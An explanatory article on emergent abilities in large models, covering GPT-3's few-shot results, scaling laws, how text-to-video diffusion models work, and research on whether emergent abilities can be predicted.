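# Emergent capabilities from scale: the GPT-3 precedent and video models

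## Background: how language and video models are trained and scaled

Emergent capabilities are abilities that a machine-learning model gains as its developers make it larger, without being trained specifically for them. The usual example is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI presented in 2020. OpenAI trained it only to continue text, but it could also translate, answer trivia questions and do some arithmetic, and it did these things better than smaller models built the same way. Developers of text-to-video models, which generate clips from written descriptions, expect their models to gain new abilities as they grow too, because they resemble language models.

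### Predicting the next token

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. For any stretch of text, the model gives each token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. Training compares these probabilities with the token that follows and adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers, also called weights, that determine its output) so that the right token becomes slightly more probable. Nobody labels the text, for example by marking which passages are translations and which are sums. To generate text, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the end and predicts again.

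The error at each position is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so it is 0.69 if that probability was a half and 2.30 if it was a tenth. The pretraining loss is the average of this error over text the model has not seen. Researchers often quote perplexity instead, which is the exponential of the loss and can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. On the Penn Treebank, an old language-modelling benchmark, GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5 (a loss of about 3.0), compared with 35.8 for the best earlier model under the same conditions.

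Those figures come from the GPT-3 paper by Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*. They trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each. About 60% of the training text came from a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a public scrape of the web, and most of the rest came from a more selective web collection and from books. All eight models were transformers, networks in which the computation at each position can use information from other positions. A language model uses only earlier positions, and these models could use up to 2,048 tokens.

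Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in a training run, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token. Two of these, a multiplication and an addition, pass the token through the network, and the other four or so are used to calculate how to adjust the parameters. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so its training took about 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP. The other common unit is the PF-day, the work of a machine that performs 10^15 operations a second for one day, or 8.64 × 10^19 FLOP. GPT-3 took about 3,640 PF-days, and the smallest model in the GPT-3 family took 2.6.

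GPT-3 is small by current standards, though perhaps by less than people assume. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year each took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report. That limit is about 320 times GPT-3's training compute, and McCandlish said many of the models were far below it.

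### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to many training runs, for how loss falls as model size, data or training compute grows. Kaplan and McCandlish's team, then at OpenAI, trained transformers of up to 1.5 billion parameters. They found that loss follows a power law in each of the three quantities, as long as the other two are not holding it back. For compute, with C in PF-days and a model of the best size for the budget, their fit was:

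L = (3.1 × 10^8 / C)^0.050

The formula gives a loss of about 1.76 for GPT-3's 3,640 PF-days of compute and about 1.57 for ten times as much. Every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 11%, so halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. These ratios mean more than the absolute values, because the constant depends on the tokenizer and the dataset. For parameters alone the exponent is 0.076, so doubling the size of the model cuts the loss by about 5%. Brown and colleagues tested the law with GPT-3, extending the compute trend by two more orders of magnitude, and saw only small deviations.

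The advice that Kaplan and colleagues drew from their fits held up less well. With ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times larger but only 1.8 times as much data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models and concluded that the two should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the disagreement to the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, which training normally lowers as it goes on. The earlier team had used one schedule for all runs, and this made training on less data look worse than it would have with a schedule of the right length. The new formula had separate terms for the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

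L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not fully predictable. The second term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the third is the loss added by limited training data. To test the formula, the team trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla beat both Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks.

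So a "larger" model may have more parameters or more training compute, and a model can have more of one but less of the other. Chinchilla has well under half of GPT-3's parameters but used nearly twice its training compute. It was trained on 20 tokens per parameter, compared with fewer than two for GPT-3. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a ratio of 20 only minimises training loss for a fixed training budget, and that developers often train small models for much longer because they need less compute to run. A claim that some ability "appears at 10 billion parameters" therefore means little without the amount of training data. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further one extrapolates beyond the compute of the runs used to fit it.

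Scaling laws predict a model's loss but don't predict what it will be able to do. Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have no bearing on any particular task. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, point out that loss follows a smooth curve, while performance on single tasks may rise steadily, level off or get worse with scale. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published a record of the company's model losses, measured on its internal code, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. GPT-3.5 could hold a fluent conversation at a loss of about 0.99, and a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. Pachocki emphasises that nobody could predict which abilities would appear at which loss.

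Loss is loosely linked to ability. Jared Kaplan, lead author of the 2020 scaling paper and now chief science officer of Anthropic, still recommends using loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining (*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). However, a fitted curve cannot predict better methods. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. Pachocki attributes the change mostly to long-term investments in research and compute.

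### Directing a trained model at a task

After pretraining, a language model continues text, so users need a way to turn that into translation or arithmetic. In fine-tuning, the older method, developers train the model further on examples of one task, typically thousands to hundreds of thousands, which changes its weights. In-context learning leaves the weights unchanged and puts the task into the input. In the zero-shot setting, the input contains only an instruction, such as a request to translate a sentence into French. In the few-shot setting, it also contains a few worked examples, usually between 10 and 100 for GPT-3 because that was how many would fit. Brown and colleagues deliberately used the term "in-context learning" without specifying whether the model learns something new from the examples or recognises a task from its training.

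Chain-of-thought prompting, which gets a model to write out intermediate steps before its answer, makes models much more capable without lowering their pretraining loss. OpenAI lists this among the drawbacks of loss as a measure of progress. Reinforcement learning, a further stage of training that rewards successful outputs, also raises ability without changing pretraining loss. Kaplan's figures, reported in IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news article, show how large the effect can be. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have a loss of about 0.90, but they score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137.

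GPT-3's 2020 results came from pretraining and prompting, without fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. Language models in 2026 have had a good deal of both, so their skills are weak evidence for what a video model might gain from scale alone.

### How a text-to-video model works

Most current video models are video diffusion transformers, which turn noise into a video over many small steps. *Scaling Video Generation for Reasoning* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains small models of this kind from scratch on simulated clips of a Rubik's Cube. Its method combines the same main parts as larger systems such as Wan and HunyuanVideo.

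The first part is compression. A video contains far too many pixels to process directly, so an encoder network converts it into a smaller array of numbers called latents, and a matching decoder converts latents back into pixels. Developers train this pair (a variational autoencoder, or VAE) in advance and then leave it fixed. One of Guo's clips has 81 frames of 256 by 256 pixels with three colour values each, or nearly 16 million numbers. The encoder reduces it to 21 latent frames containing about 344,000 numbers, a roughly 46-fold reduction. This compression need not lose much of importance. In 100 test videos, encoding and decoding preserved every sticker colour that the researchers checked.

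Next comes the noise. Training takes the latents x of a real video and an array z of random noise of the same size, and mixes them in a proportion s between 0 and 1:

m = (1 − s)x + s·z

The mixture is the clean video at s = 0 and pure noise at s = 1. The transformer receives m and s and predicts the velocity v = z − x, the direction from the clean video towards the noise. The training loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted and true velocity. Some diffusion models predict the noise z instead, which is nearly equivalent because either quantity can be calculated from the other, given m and s. The prediction also gives an estimate of the clean video at any point, since x = m − s·v. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) use a form of this equation in *Demystifying Video Reasoning* to look at unfinished videos during generation.

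A separate language network converts the prompt into arrays of numbers, which the transformer receives along with the noisy latents. Training on videos paired with descriptions makes the model's predictions depend on the prompt. Many models, including Guo's, also accept a starting image. The prompts for Guo's models list the turns of the cube to carry out.

Generation reverses this process, starting from pure noise at s = 1. At each step, the transformer predicts the velocity and the program moves the latents a short way in the opposite direction, until s reaches 0. This takes 16 steps in one of Guo's models. The decoder then turns the latents into visible frames.

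The pretraining loss of such a video model serves the same purpose as a language model's, and researchers have fitted scaling laws to it too. But it is a squared error in latent space, while a language model's loss is based on the logarithm of a probability, so their values can't be compared. It also measures how well the model removes noise from real videos, not whether a video generated from scratch shows the right events. In the cube experiments, larger models with lower loss did not reliably produce more accurate videos than smaller ones. The largest model in these experiments had a billion parameters and had used 3.14 PF-days of compute when it reached its headline result, less than a thousandth of what GPT-3 used.

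Video models also differ in the order in which they generate frames. Autoregressive models generate frames, or short groups of frames, in chronological order, each based on the ones before. This is closer to how a language model works, although each group still goes through its own series of denoising steps. A characteristic weakness of this approach is that the earlier frames come from real videos during training but from the model's own output during generation, where a mistake in one frame can spoil those that follow. Bidirectional models generate all the frames jointly. As Wang and colleagues describe, every frame can draw on every other at each denoising step, including later ones, and the whole clip sharpens at once. The model therefore doesn't work out events in the order they appear on screen, whereas a language model that writes out its reasoning produces the first step before the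 second.

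## In-context learning in GPT-3: what was measured

Brown and colleagues described GPT-3's abilities as the product of two nested loops. The outer loop is pretraining, in which many small adjustments to the weights build up a broad set of skills, including continuing patterns. The inner loop runs while the trained model processes a single input. If the input lists several English words with their French equivalents, the model can use those earlier lines when processing later ones, making a French word the most likely continuation. The team called the two loops together "meta-learning" and the inner loop "in-context learning". Pretraining gives the inner loop some practice because documents sometimes repeat a small task, as a vocabulary list does.

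Fine-tuning continues the outer loop on a single task, updating the model's weights. The inner loop leaves the weights unchanged, so the next input can set a completely different task, and developers don't need a new labelled dataset for each one. It also avoids a risk of fine-tuning, which is that a large model trained on a narrow dataset can learn accidental regularities in it, so that its test score exaggerates its ability.

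### What GPT-2 had managed

A year before GPT-3, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) presented GPT-2 in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*. OpenAI trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 8 million web pages. The researchers already suspected that a large enough language model would learn tasks from demonstrations that occur naturally on the web, such as an article that quotes a French phrase and then translates it.

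To get translations from GPT-2, OpenAI's researchers gave it pairs of English and French sentences, followed by a new English sentence. It scored 5 BLEU into French and 11.5 into English (BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation, on a scale from 0 to 100). To get summaries, they added "TL;DR:" after an article, and the summaries scored 6.4 points lower without it. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, GPT-2 scored 55 out of 100 with no training on the task, which matched or beat three of four systems trained on CoQA's 127,000 question-answer pairs. But it correctly answered only 4.1% of Natural Questions, a set of factual questions given here without supporting text. OpenAI called such abilities "rudimentary" in its public announcement of GPT-2, *Better language models and their implications* (2019).

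With examples in its input, GPT-3 scored 85 on CoQA, 29.9% on Natural Questions, 32.6 BLEU translating into French, and 39.2 BLEU translating from French. Scale doesn't explain all of the improvement over GPT-2, because the training text also differed. Radford's team had deliberately filtered pages in other languages out of GPT-2's training text, leaving about 10 megabytes of French, while 7% of GPT-3's training text was not in English. Comparing the eight GPT-3 models with one another isolates the effect of scale better, because they had the same mixture of training text and the same number of training tokens.

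### The design of the experiments

Brown and colleagues tested each model zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot. In the one-shot setting, they gave the model an instruction and a single example. In the few-shot setting, they put a new random set of examples from the benchmark's training set before each test question. For multiple-choice questions, they compared the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers. For other questions, the model wrote its own answer, which they scored as all-or-nothing or with partial credit, depending on the standard practice for that benchmark.

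Each of the eight models after the first is 1.7 to 2.8 times the size of the one before, except the last, which is more than 13 times the size of the 13-billion-parameter model before it. An ability that differs greatly between the last two models may therefore have grown gradually at sizes in between, which the team never trained.

A widely reproduced graph in the paper averages results on 42 benchmarks scored by accuracy. Zero-shot accuracy rises steadily with model size, and few-shot accuracy rises faster. The team advised against treating this average as a rigorous benchmark in itself.

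### Symbol removal and other word puzzles

To test tasks that the training text was unlikely to contain, the team invented five word puzzles and made 10,000 examples of each from common English words. In the symbol-removal puzzle, a random punctuation mark or space separates each letter from the next, and the model has to recover the original word, such as "succession" from "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n". This is harder for a language model than it looks, because GPT-3's tokens average about 0.7 of a word. The model doesn't receive words as strings of letters, so it has to have learned how tokens are spelled.

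"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" plots accuracy at removing random symbols from a word against the number of examples in the prompt, from none up to 100. These "in-context learning curves" climb more steeply for larger models, and adding an instruction in plain English also improves accuracy. With 100 examples, the full GPT-3 removed the symbols correctly 66.9% of the time.

The table gives few-shot scores for this puzzle and some other tasks. The scores come from the full results that Brown and colleagues published, with TriviaQA, HellaSwag and ANLI rounded to whole numbers. A few scores differ slightly from those in their main text (for example, symbol removal is 67.2% in the table and 66.9% in the main text).

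| Few-shot accuracy, % | 125M | 350M | 760M | 1.3B | 2.7B | 6.7B | 13B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (trivia questions) | 7 | 16 | 27 | 32 | 42 | 52 | 58 | 71 |
| HellaSwag (choosing an ending) | 34 | 43 | 51 | 55 | 63 | 67 | 71 | 79 |
| Symbol removal | 0.1 | 0.3 | 2.2 | 4.2 | 6.6 | 11.0 | 27.3 | 67.2 |
| Cycled letters ("lyinevitab") | 4.6 | 9.3 | 10.7 | 14.5 | 16.7 | 21.9 | 27.7 | 37.9 |
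| Anagrams, two letters fixed at each end | 1.9 | 4.8 | 7.6 | 9.9 | 12.6 | 18.9 | 25.6 | 39.7 |
| Anagrams, one letter fixed at each end | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 8.4 | 15.1 |
| Reversed words | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Two-digit addition | 2.0 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 8.9 | 11.9 | 55.5 | 100.0 |
| Three-digit addition | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 8.4 | 80.4 |
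| Two-digit multiplication | 1.4 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 4.3 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 29.2 |
| ANLI, round 1 (chance is 33%) | 32 | 33 | 31 | 33 | 34 | 33 | 33 | 37 |

Much of the apparent leap in symbol-removal accuracy at the largest model, from 27.3% to 67.2%, comes from the spacing of the model sizes. Accuracy rose by 16 points between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters, slightly less than a doubling in size, and by 40 points between 13 and 175 billion, nearly four doublings. The gain per doubling was therefore smaller over the last step.

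### Arithmetic

The arithmetic tests covered ten kinds of problem, with 2,000 random examples of each, and counted only exact answers as correct. In the few-shot setting, the full GPT-3 got 98.9% of two-digit subtractions and 94.2% of three-digit ones right. Its accuracy fell to about 25% on four-digit problems and 10% on five-digit ones. It solved 21.3% of problems with two operations on single digits, such as 9 × (7 + 5). The 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit addition and subtraction right about half the time and everything else less than 10% of the time.

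These results later became standard examples in discussions of emergent abilities, including the 2022 list that gave the term its current meaning. The two-digit addition score rises abruptly, but mostly below GPT-3's size, from 11.9% at 6.7 billion parameters to 55.5% at 13 billion. The three-digit addition score rises from 8.4% to 80.4% between 13 and 175 billion parameters, but no model was tested between those sizes, so these results can't show whether the rise was sudden.

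The results also depend on the number of examples in the prompt. The 13-billion-parameter model scored 73.0% on two-digit addition with one example but 55.5% with 50. The full model scored 76.9% with no examples, so it could already do most of these sums, and the examples mainly made it more reliable.

### Smooth trends on most tasks

Brown and colleagues reported "relatively smooth scaling" on most tasks in all three settings. The trivia and story-ending scores in the table are typical. Translation also improved steadily with model size for all six language pairs they tried, as did the writing of fake news. The team gave each model three real news articles and a new headline, then asked people whether a human or a machine had written the resulting article. Participants were right 76% of the time for the smallest model and 52% for the largest, barely better than chance.

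"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" also reports that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often grew with model size. On Natural Questions, examples added about 1 point to the smallest model's score and 15 to the largest's. The paper suggests this may mean that larger models are better at in-context learning. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a model that scores near zero with or without examples has little room to show a gap. But on TriviaQA the gap shrank from 16 points at 13 billion parameters to 7 at 175 billion, and examples made little difference to GPT-3's scores on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, or on school science questions.

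LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, gives better evidence because the effect of adding examples changes direction with model size. Given only the passage, a model may choose a word that fits but does not end the sentence. The examples therefore presented the task as filling in a blank with exactly one word. Several such examples raised GPT-3's accuracy from 76.2% to 86.4% but lowered the smallest model's by about 20 points. A single example didn't help at any size.

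Few-shot prompting still trailed the best fine-tuned systems on most benchmarks. On SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tasks, GPT-3 averaged 71.8% with 32 examples per task. BERT-Large, an older and much smaller model, scored 69.0% after fine-tuning on 125,000 examples, and the best fine-tuned system scored 89.0%.

### Where GPT-3 failed

No model in the family could reverse the spelling of a word, even with 100 examples. GPT-3 also did badly on tasks that compare two pieces of text. On WiC, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, it scored 49.4%, no better than guessing, whereas the fine-tuned BERT-Large reached 69.6%. The team tried several phrasings of the question without success. ANLI asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using questions that had fooled earlier models. All the smaller GPT-3 models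 scored at chance on ANLI. The full model did somewhat better on the third and last round of questions, where it closed almost half the gap between guessing and the best fine-tuned system.

Brown and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, that reading in one direction might be the cause, since a model that uses only earlier positions cannot reread the first sentence in light of the second. The overall trend hid large differences between tasks.

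### Test questions in the training data

Much of the training text came from the web, where many benchmark questions also appear. The team tried to filter them out, but a bug left some in and retraining would have cost too much, so they flagged every test question that shared a run of about 13 words with the training text and scored the models again on the rest. This strict rule flagged more than half the questions in a quarter of the benchmarks, but most scores hardly changed. The largest concerns were PIQA, where the score fell by 3 points, and the Winograd test of what a pronoun refers to, where it fell by 2.6. The training text contained 132 of the 273 Winograd questions in some form.

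The team searched the training text for their three-digit arithmetic problems in two common written forms and found 17 of 2,000 additions and 2 of 2,000 subtractions. GPT-3's wrong answers also often looked like slips in a calculation, such as failing to carry a 1. Memorised answers can therefore explain very little of the arithmetic, unless the problems appeared in forms the search missed. The overlap check was uninformative for the symbol-removal task because it ignored all characters except letters.

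### Learning a task or recognising it

A model may have seen a task in training even if it never saw the test answers. Brown and colleagues left open whether in-context learning is real learning or recognition. They described a range of possibilities, from training text that contains examples just like those in the prompt, through familiar tasks in a new format, to learning a skill from scratch. Translation clearly belongs towards the familiar end, since the 64 sentence pairs in their prompts are too few to learn French from.

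"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" presents made-up words and word puzzles as its best candidates for real learning. After reading a definition of the invented verb "screeg", to swing a sword at something, GPT-3 used it in a more or less sensible sentence. On the symbol-removal puzzle, its accuracy was 8.3% with only an instruction, 45.4% with one example and 67.2% with 100. The first example probably helped mostly by making the task clear, since a single word is unlikely to teach a model to spell. It is harder to explain the 22-point gain from the other 99 examples that way.

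In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested whether language models use the content of the examples in their prompts. They gave the models classification and multiple-choice tasks, such as deciding whether a review is positive or negative, with 16 examples whose answers had been replaced by random ones. Scores fell by only 0 to 5 points across six models, from 774 million parameters up to GPT-3, although a model that learned the task from these examples should have done badly. In follow-up tests, two of the smaller models still scored clearly higher with examples whose answers were all wrong than with no examples.

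Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the answers with random English words, so that the prompt no longer showed which answers were possible, lowered scores by 5 to 16 points in models that predicted the answer directly. Replacing the questions with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most cases. These results suggest that the examples mainly affect which of its existing skills a model uses and how it presents the answer.

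Most of those models were small, however, and GPT-3 took only 6 of the 26 tests. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, therefore varied size systematically and defined two processes. In task recognition, the model uses the inputs and the labels in its examples but not the way they are paired. If the examples are pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ) and the new input is x, a model that only recognises tasks gives every possible answer y a probability that satisfies:

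p(y | x, {(xᵢ, yᵢ)}) = p(y | x, {xᵢ}, {yᵢ})

Shuffling the labels among the examples wouldn't change the model's answer in task recognition. It could in task learning, where the model can learn a relationship between inputs and labels that wasn't in its pretraining data.

To isolate recognition, Pan and colleagues used random labels, as Min's team had. To isolate learning, they removed the instructions and replaced the labels with numbers, reassigned for each prompt, so that 1 might mean "positive" in one prompt and "negative" in the next. They ran both tests on 16 datasets with GPT-3 models from 350 million to 175 billion parameters and with the OPT and LLaMA model families.

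Task recognition barely improved with larger models or more examples. With eight randomly labelled examples, the smallest GPT-3 model already beat guessing by about 10 points. Task learning was weak in small models and improved with both model size and the number of examples. With 16 examples, the full GPT-3 did as well when arbitrary numbers replaced the labels as it did with the real labels. These gains were smaller on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence implies another.

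A tougher test makes the examples contradict what a model already knows. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) reversed all the labels in the examples, so that good reviews were labeled negative and bad ones positive. They scored answers against the true labels, so a model that followed the examples should score below chance (50%). OpenAI's later model text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. None of the original GPT-3 models fell clearly below chance. The reversed examples cancelled the largest one's prior knowledge, but did not get it to follow the reversed labels consistently.

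Text-davinci-002 is poor evidence for the effect of scale, because OpenAI had not disclosed its size and had trained it to follow instructions. Google's PaLM models are better evidence, since the versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters had the same training data. The larger ones followed the reversed labels, with scores as low as 31%. Instruction training after pretraining weakened this ability, and scores no longer fell below chance, but it made the models better at learning arbitrary labels such as "foo" and "bar".

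These experiments show that scale improves more than recognition, but the learning they measure is modest. A model can learn that "foo" means a positive review only if it can already tell positive reviews from negative ones. Pan and colleagues acknowledged that matching new labels to old concepts might itself be an advanced form of recognition. None of these teams repeated their tests on symbol removal or arithmetic, where the model has to produce an answer instead of choosing a label.

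Researchers have since looked for task recognition and task learning inside the networks. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, found that the two processes compete during pretraining, and that models in which they competed more were worse at in-context learning. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) traces them to separate attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier positions it draws information from. The researchers disabled the few per cent of heads most involved in each process and measured how much performance fell. When a prompt combined two tasks, such as naming a country's capital and then transforming another word, each task relied on its own learning heads, while recognition heads supported both.

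Recognition also takes a form that researchers can move from one input to another. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) describes copying the internal activity that a set of examples produces into a prompt without examples or instructions, where the model still performs the task. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) examines small transformers trained on sequences from a fixed set of random processes, 64 in one case. One attention head averages over the whole sequence to produce a "task vector", and during training the information in this vector grows towards the six bits needed to identify one of the 64 processes. This is a very pure form of recognition, but the setting is far simpler than language.

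It is still unclear whether GPT-3 learned symbol removal from its prompt. *In-Context Learning for Robots* (2026), a survey, distinguishes between choosing a familiar task, combining familiar rules and inferring a new rule. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) tests which parts of a rule a model recovers from its examples, since a right answer alone doesn't show this. The clearest evidence that transformers can infer new rules comes from studies in which models work out mathematical functions absent from their training. According to the robotics survey, controlled experiments of this kind link more general learning to the variety of tasks in the training data.

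## What makes an ability emergent, and whether it can be predicted

Some of GPT-3's scores rose steadily with model size, while others stayed near zero and then rose sharply. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent "if it is not present in smaller models but is present in larger models". In the typical pattern it describes, scores stay close to random guessing up to some critical scale and then climb well above that level. The paper states that nobody could have predicted such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. It traces the idea of emergence to "More Is Different", a 1972 essay in which the physicist Philip Anderson argued that new properties appear as systems become more complex.

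This account combines three claims: small models lack the ability, it rises sharply once it appears, and no one can predict it from the results of small models. Each can be true while the others are false.

Small models can lack an ability that larger ones gain gradually. On GPT-3's harder anagram puzzle, which fixed only one letter at each end of the word, accuracy started near zero and rose a little with each increase in model size. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes a sudden improvement in something smaller models could already do. Google's program-writing models had barely improved over two orders of magnitude in size, but the share of their programs that solved a given problem then rose from 6% to 13% as the models grew from 68 to 138 billion parameters.

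Abilities can also be unpredictable without improving suddenly. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 language tasks from an earlier study and found that only 18 improved along a smooth, predictable curve as pretraining loss fell. Some of the other 28 improved suddenly, but others got worse, changed direction, fluctuated widely or showed no trend.

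Wei and colleagues treated emergent abilities as unpredictable because small models lack them, which leaves no trend in their scores to extend. A row of zeros is indeed compatible with almost any result in larger models, but this rules out only forecasts that extrapolate from scores on the task itself. Researchers can measure other things about a small model, and most of the forecasting methods developed since 2022 do so.

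*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), reports that the 2022 definition is the most widely used in academic work. The news media often use "emergent" more loosely, for anything a model learns from next-token prediction, which would include GPT-3's steady gains on trivia. The survey also describes a stricter proposal from the complexity researchers Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell. They would call an ability emergent only if researchers can identify a simpler mechanism inside the network that explains the behaviour without reference to individual weights. Most of the 137 abilities that Wei's team catalogued have not been tested against that standard.

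### The thresholds in the 2022 catalogue

The table lists some of the main cases from the catalogue, with the smallest model in each family that showed the ability. LaMDA and PaLM are Google language models. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which guessing scores 25%.

| Ability | Model family | Parameters | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-digit addition with written working, after fine-tuning | LaMDA | 40M | 8.9 × 10^19 |
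| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13B | 2.3 × 10^22 |
| Arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers | LaMDA | 68B | about 10^23 |
| Gains from chain-of-thought on maths word problems | LaMDA | 68B | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Gains from fine-tuning on instructions | LaMDA | 68B | 1.3 × 10^23 |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175B | 3.1 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175B | 3.1 × 10^23 |
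| MMLU, 26 subjects | Gopher | 280B | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 70B | 5.0 × 10^23 |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540B | 2.5 × 10^24 |

Three of the rows (written working, chain-of-thought and fine-tuning on instructions) concern techniques. Wei and colleagues counted a technique as emergent if it had no effect on small models, or made them worse, but helped large ones. In LaMDA, for instance, asking for intermediate steps beat asking for the answer directly only in models with at least 68 billion parameters.

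LaMDA needed about five times the parameters and compute of GPT-3 to do the same arithmetic. On MMLU, the thresholds differ fourfold in parameters but only 1.6-fold in compute, because Chinchilla, the smaller model, was trained on more text. So compute is a better guide than parameter count for MMLU, but it doesn't explain the difference in arithmetic.

All these figures are also imprecise. Models trained with about 10^22 FLOP scored at chance on MMLU, and the models that did well used 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP. The change could have come anywhere in that 30- to 50-fold range.

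Better training can let an ability appear in a smaller model. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tests, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM scored above chance, while the larger GPT-3 and a 137-billion-parameter LaMDA scored close to chance. PaLM's training text had more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and it split numbers into digits, but nobody has isolated which difference mattered. Fine-tuning on instructions at first seemed to need a model with 68 billion parameters, but another team soon got it to work with 11 billion, using a different architecture.

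*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) provides the cleanest comparison, between two versions of OpenLLaMA, an open family of language models, that differed only in their training text. When the second version began to improve on MMLU and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, its loss on a shared sample of web text was higher than the first version's had been at the same point, so it needed less general skill at prediction. Even the first version rose above guessing on MMLU with about 5 × 10^22 FLOP of training, a sixth of the figure for GPT-3.

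The scale at which an ability appears therefore depends on the training recipe, the data and how the question is asked. Wei and colleagues recognised this, writing that the scale is "not an immutable property" of the ability.

### The Word in Context test

The catalogue's largest threshold is for Word in Context (WiC), the word-meaning test on which GPT-3 did no better than guessing. Brown and colleagues thought GPT-3 might have failed because it reads only from left to right, and they proposed training a model at the same scale that reads in both directions.

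PaLM succeeded on WiC with 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's compute, even though it reads from left to right, as GPT-3 does. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM had the same training data and did much worse, which suggests that scale made the difference. Before PaLM, it was plausible that GPT-3 had failed because it reads from left to right. BERT-Large, which is bidirectional, had done much better, although it had also been fine-tuned. Chinchilla, another left-to-right model, had failed when given one example, despite using more compute than GPT-3.

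A large number of parameters was not enough by itself. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that Megatron-Turing NLG, a left-to-right model with 530 billion parameters, scored 51.25% with one example and 58.46% with several. GPT-3 had reached about 55% with several examples on the development questions, but scored at chance on the official test.

PaLM's result shows that a left-to-right model can do this task, but reading direction may still matter. A bidirectional model might have done it with far less compute, as the much smaller BERT-Large did with fine-tuning. The experiment Brown and colleagues proposed would have addressed that question.

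The best current model's failure at a task is therefore weak evidence of a permanent limit, even when there is a sensible architectural explanation. That explanation still needs to be tested, ideally by changing the architecture while keeping the scale fixed. But WiC is a single case that became well known because scale solved it, so it can't show how often scale fixes a failure. Wei and colleagues list dozens of BIG-Bench tasks on which even the largest GPT-3 and PaLM models did no better than chance. They accept that some abilities may never appear, particularly on tasks very unlike anything in the training data, and that others may level off before they become useful.

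### Forecasting an ability that small models lack

Ganguli and colleagues argued early on that specific abilities are unpredictable even though loss is predictable. Performance on one task can change quickly while the average across tasks barely changes. In one of their examples, Gopher scored under 30% on MMLU in all versions below 6 billion parameters and 60% at 280 billion. However, their examples are curves drawn after the results were known, with few models near the jump, so they show that abilities can rise abruptly but not that anyone tried to predict the rise and failed.

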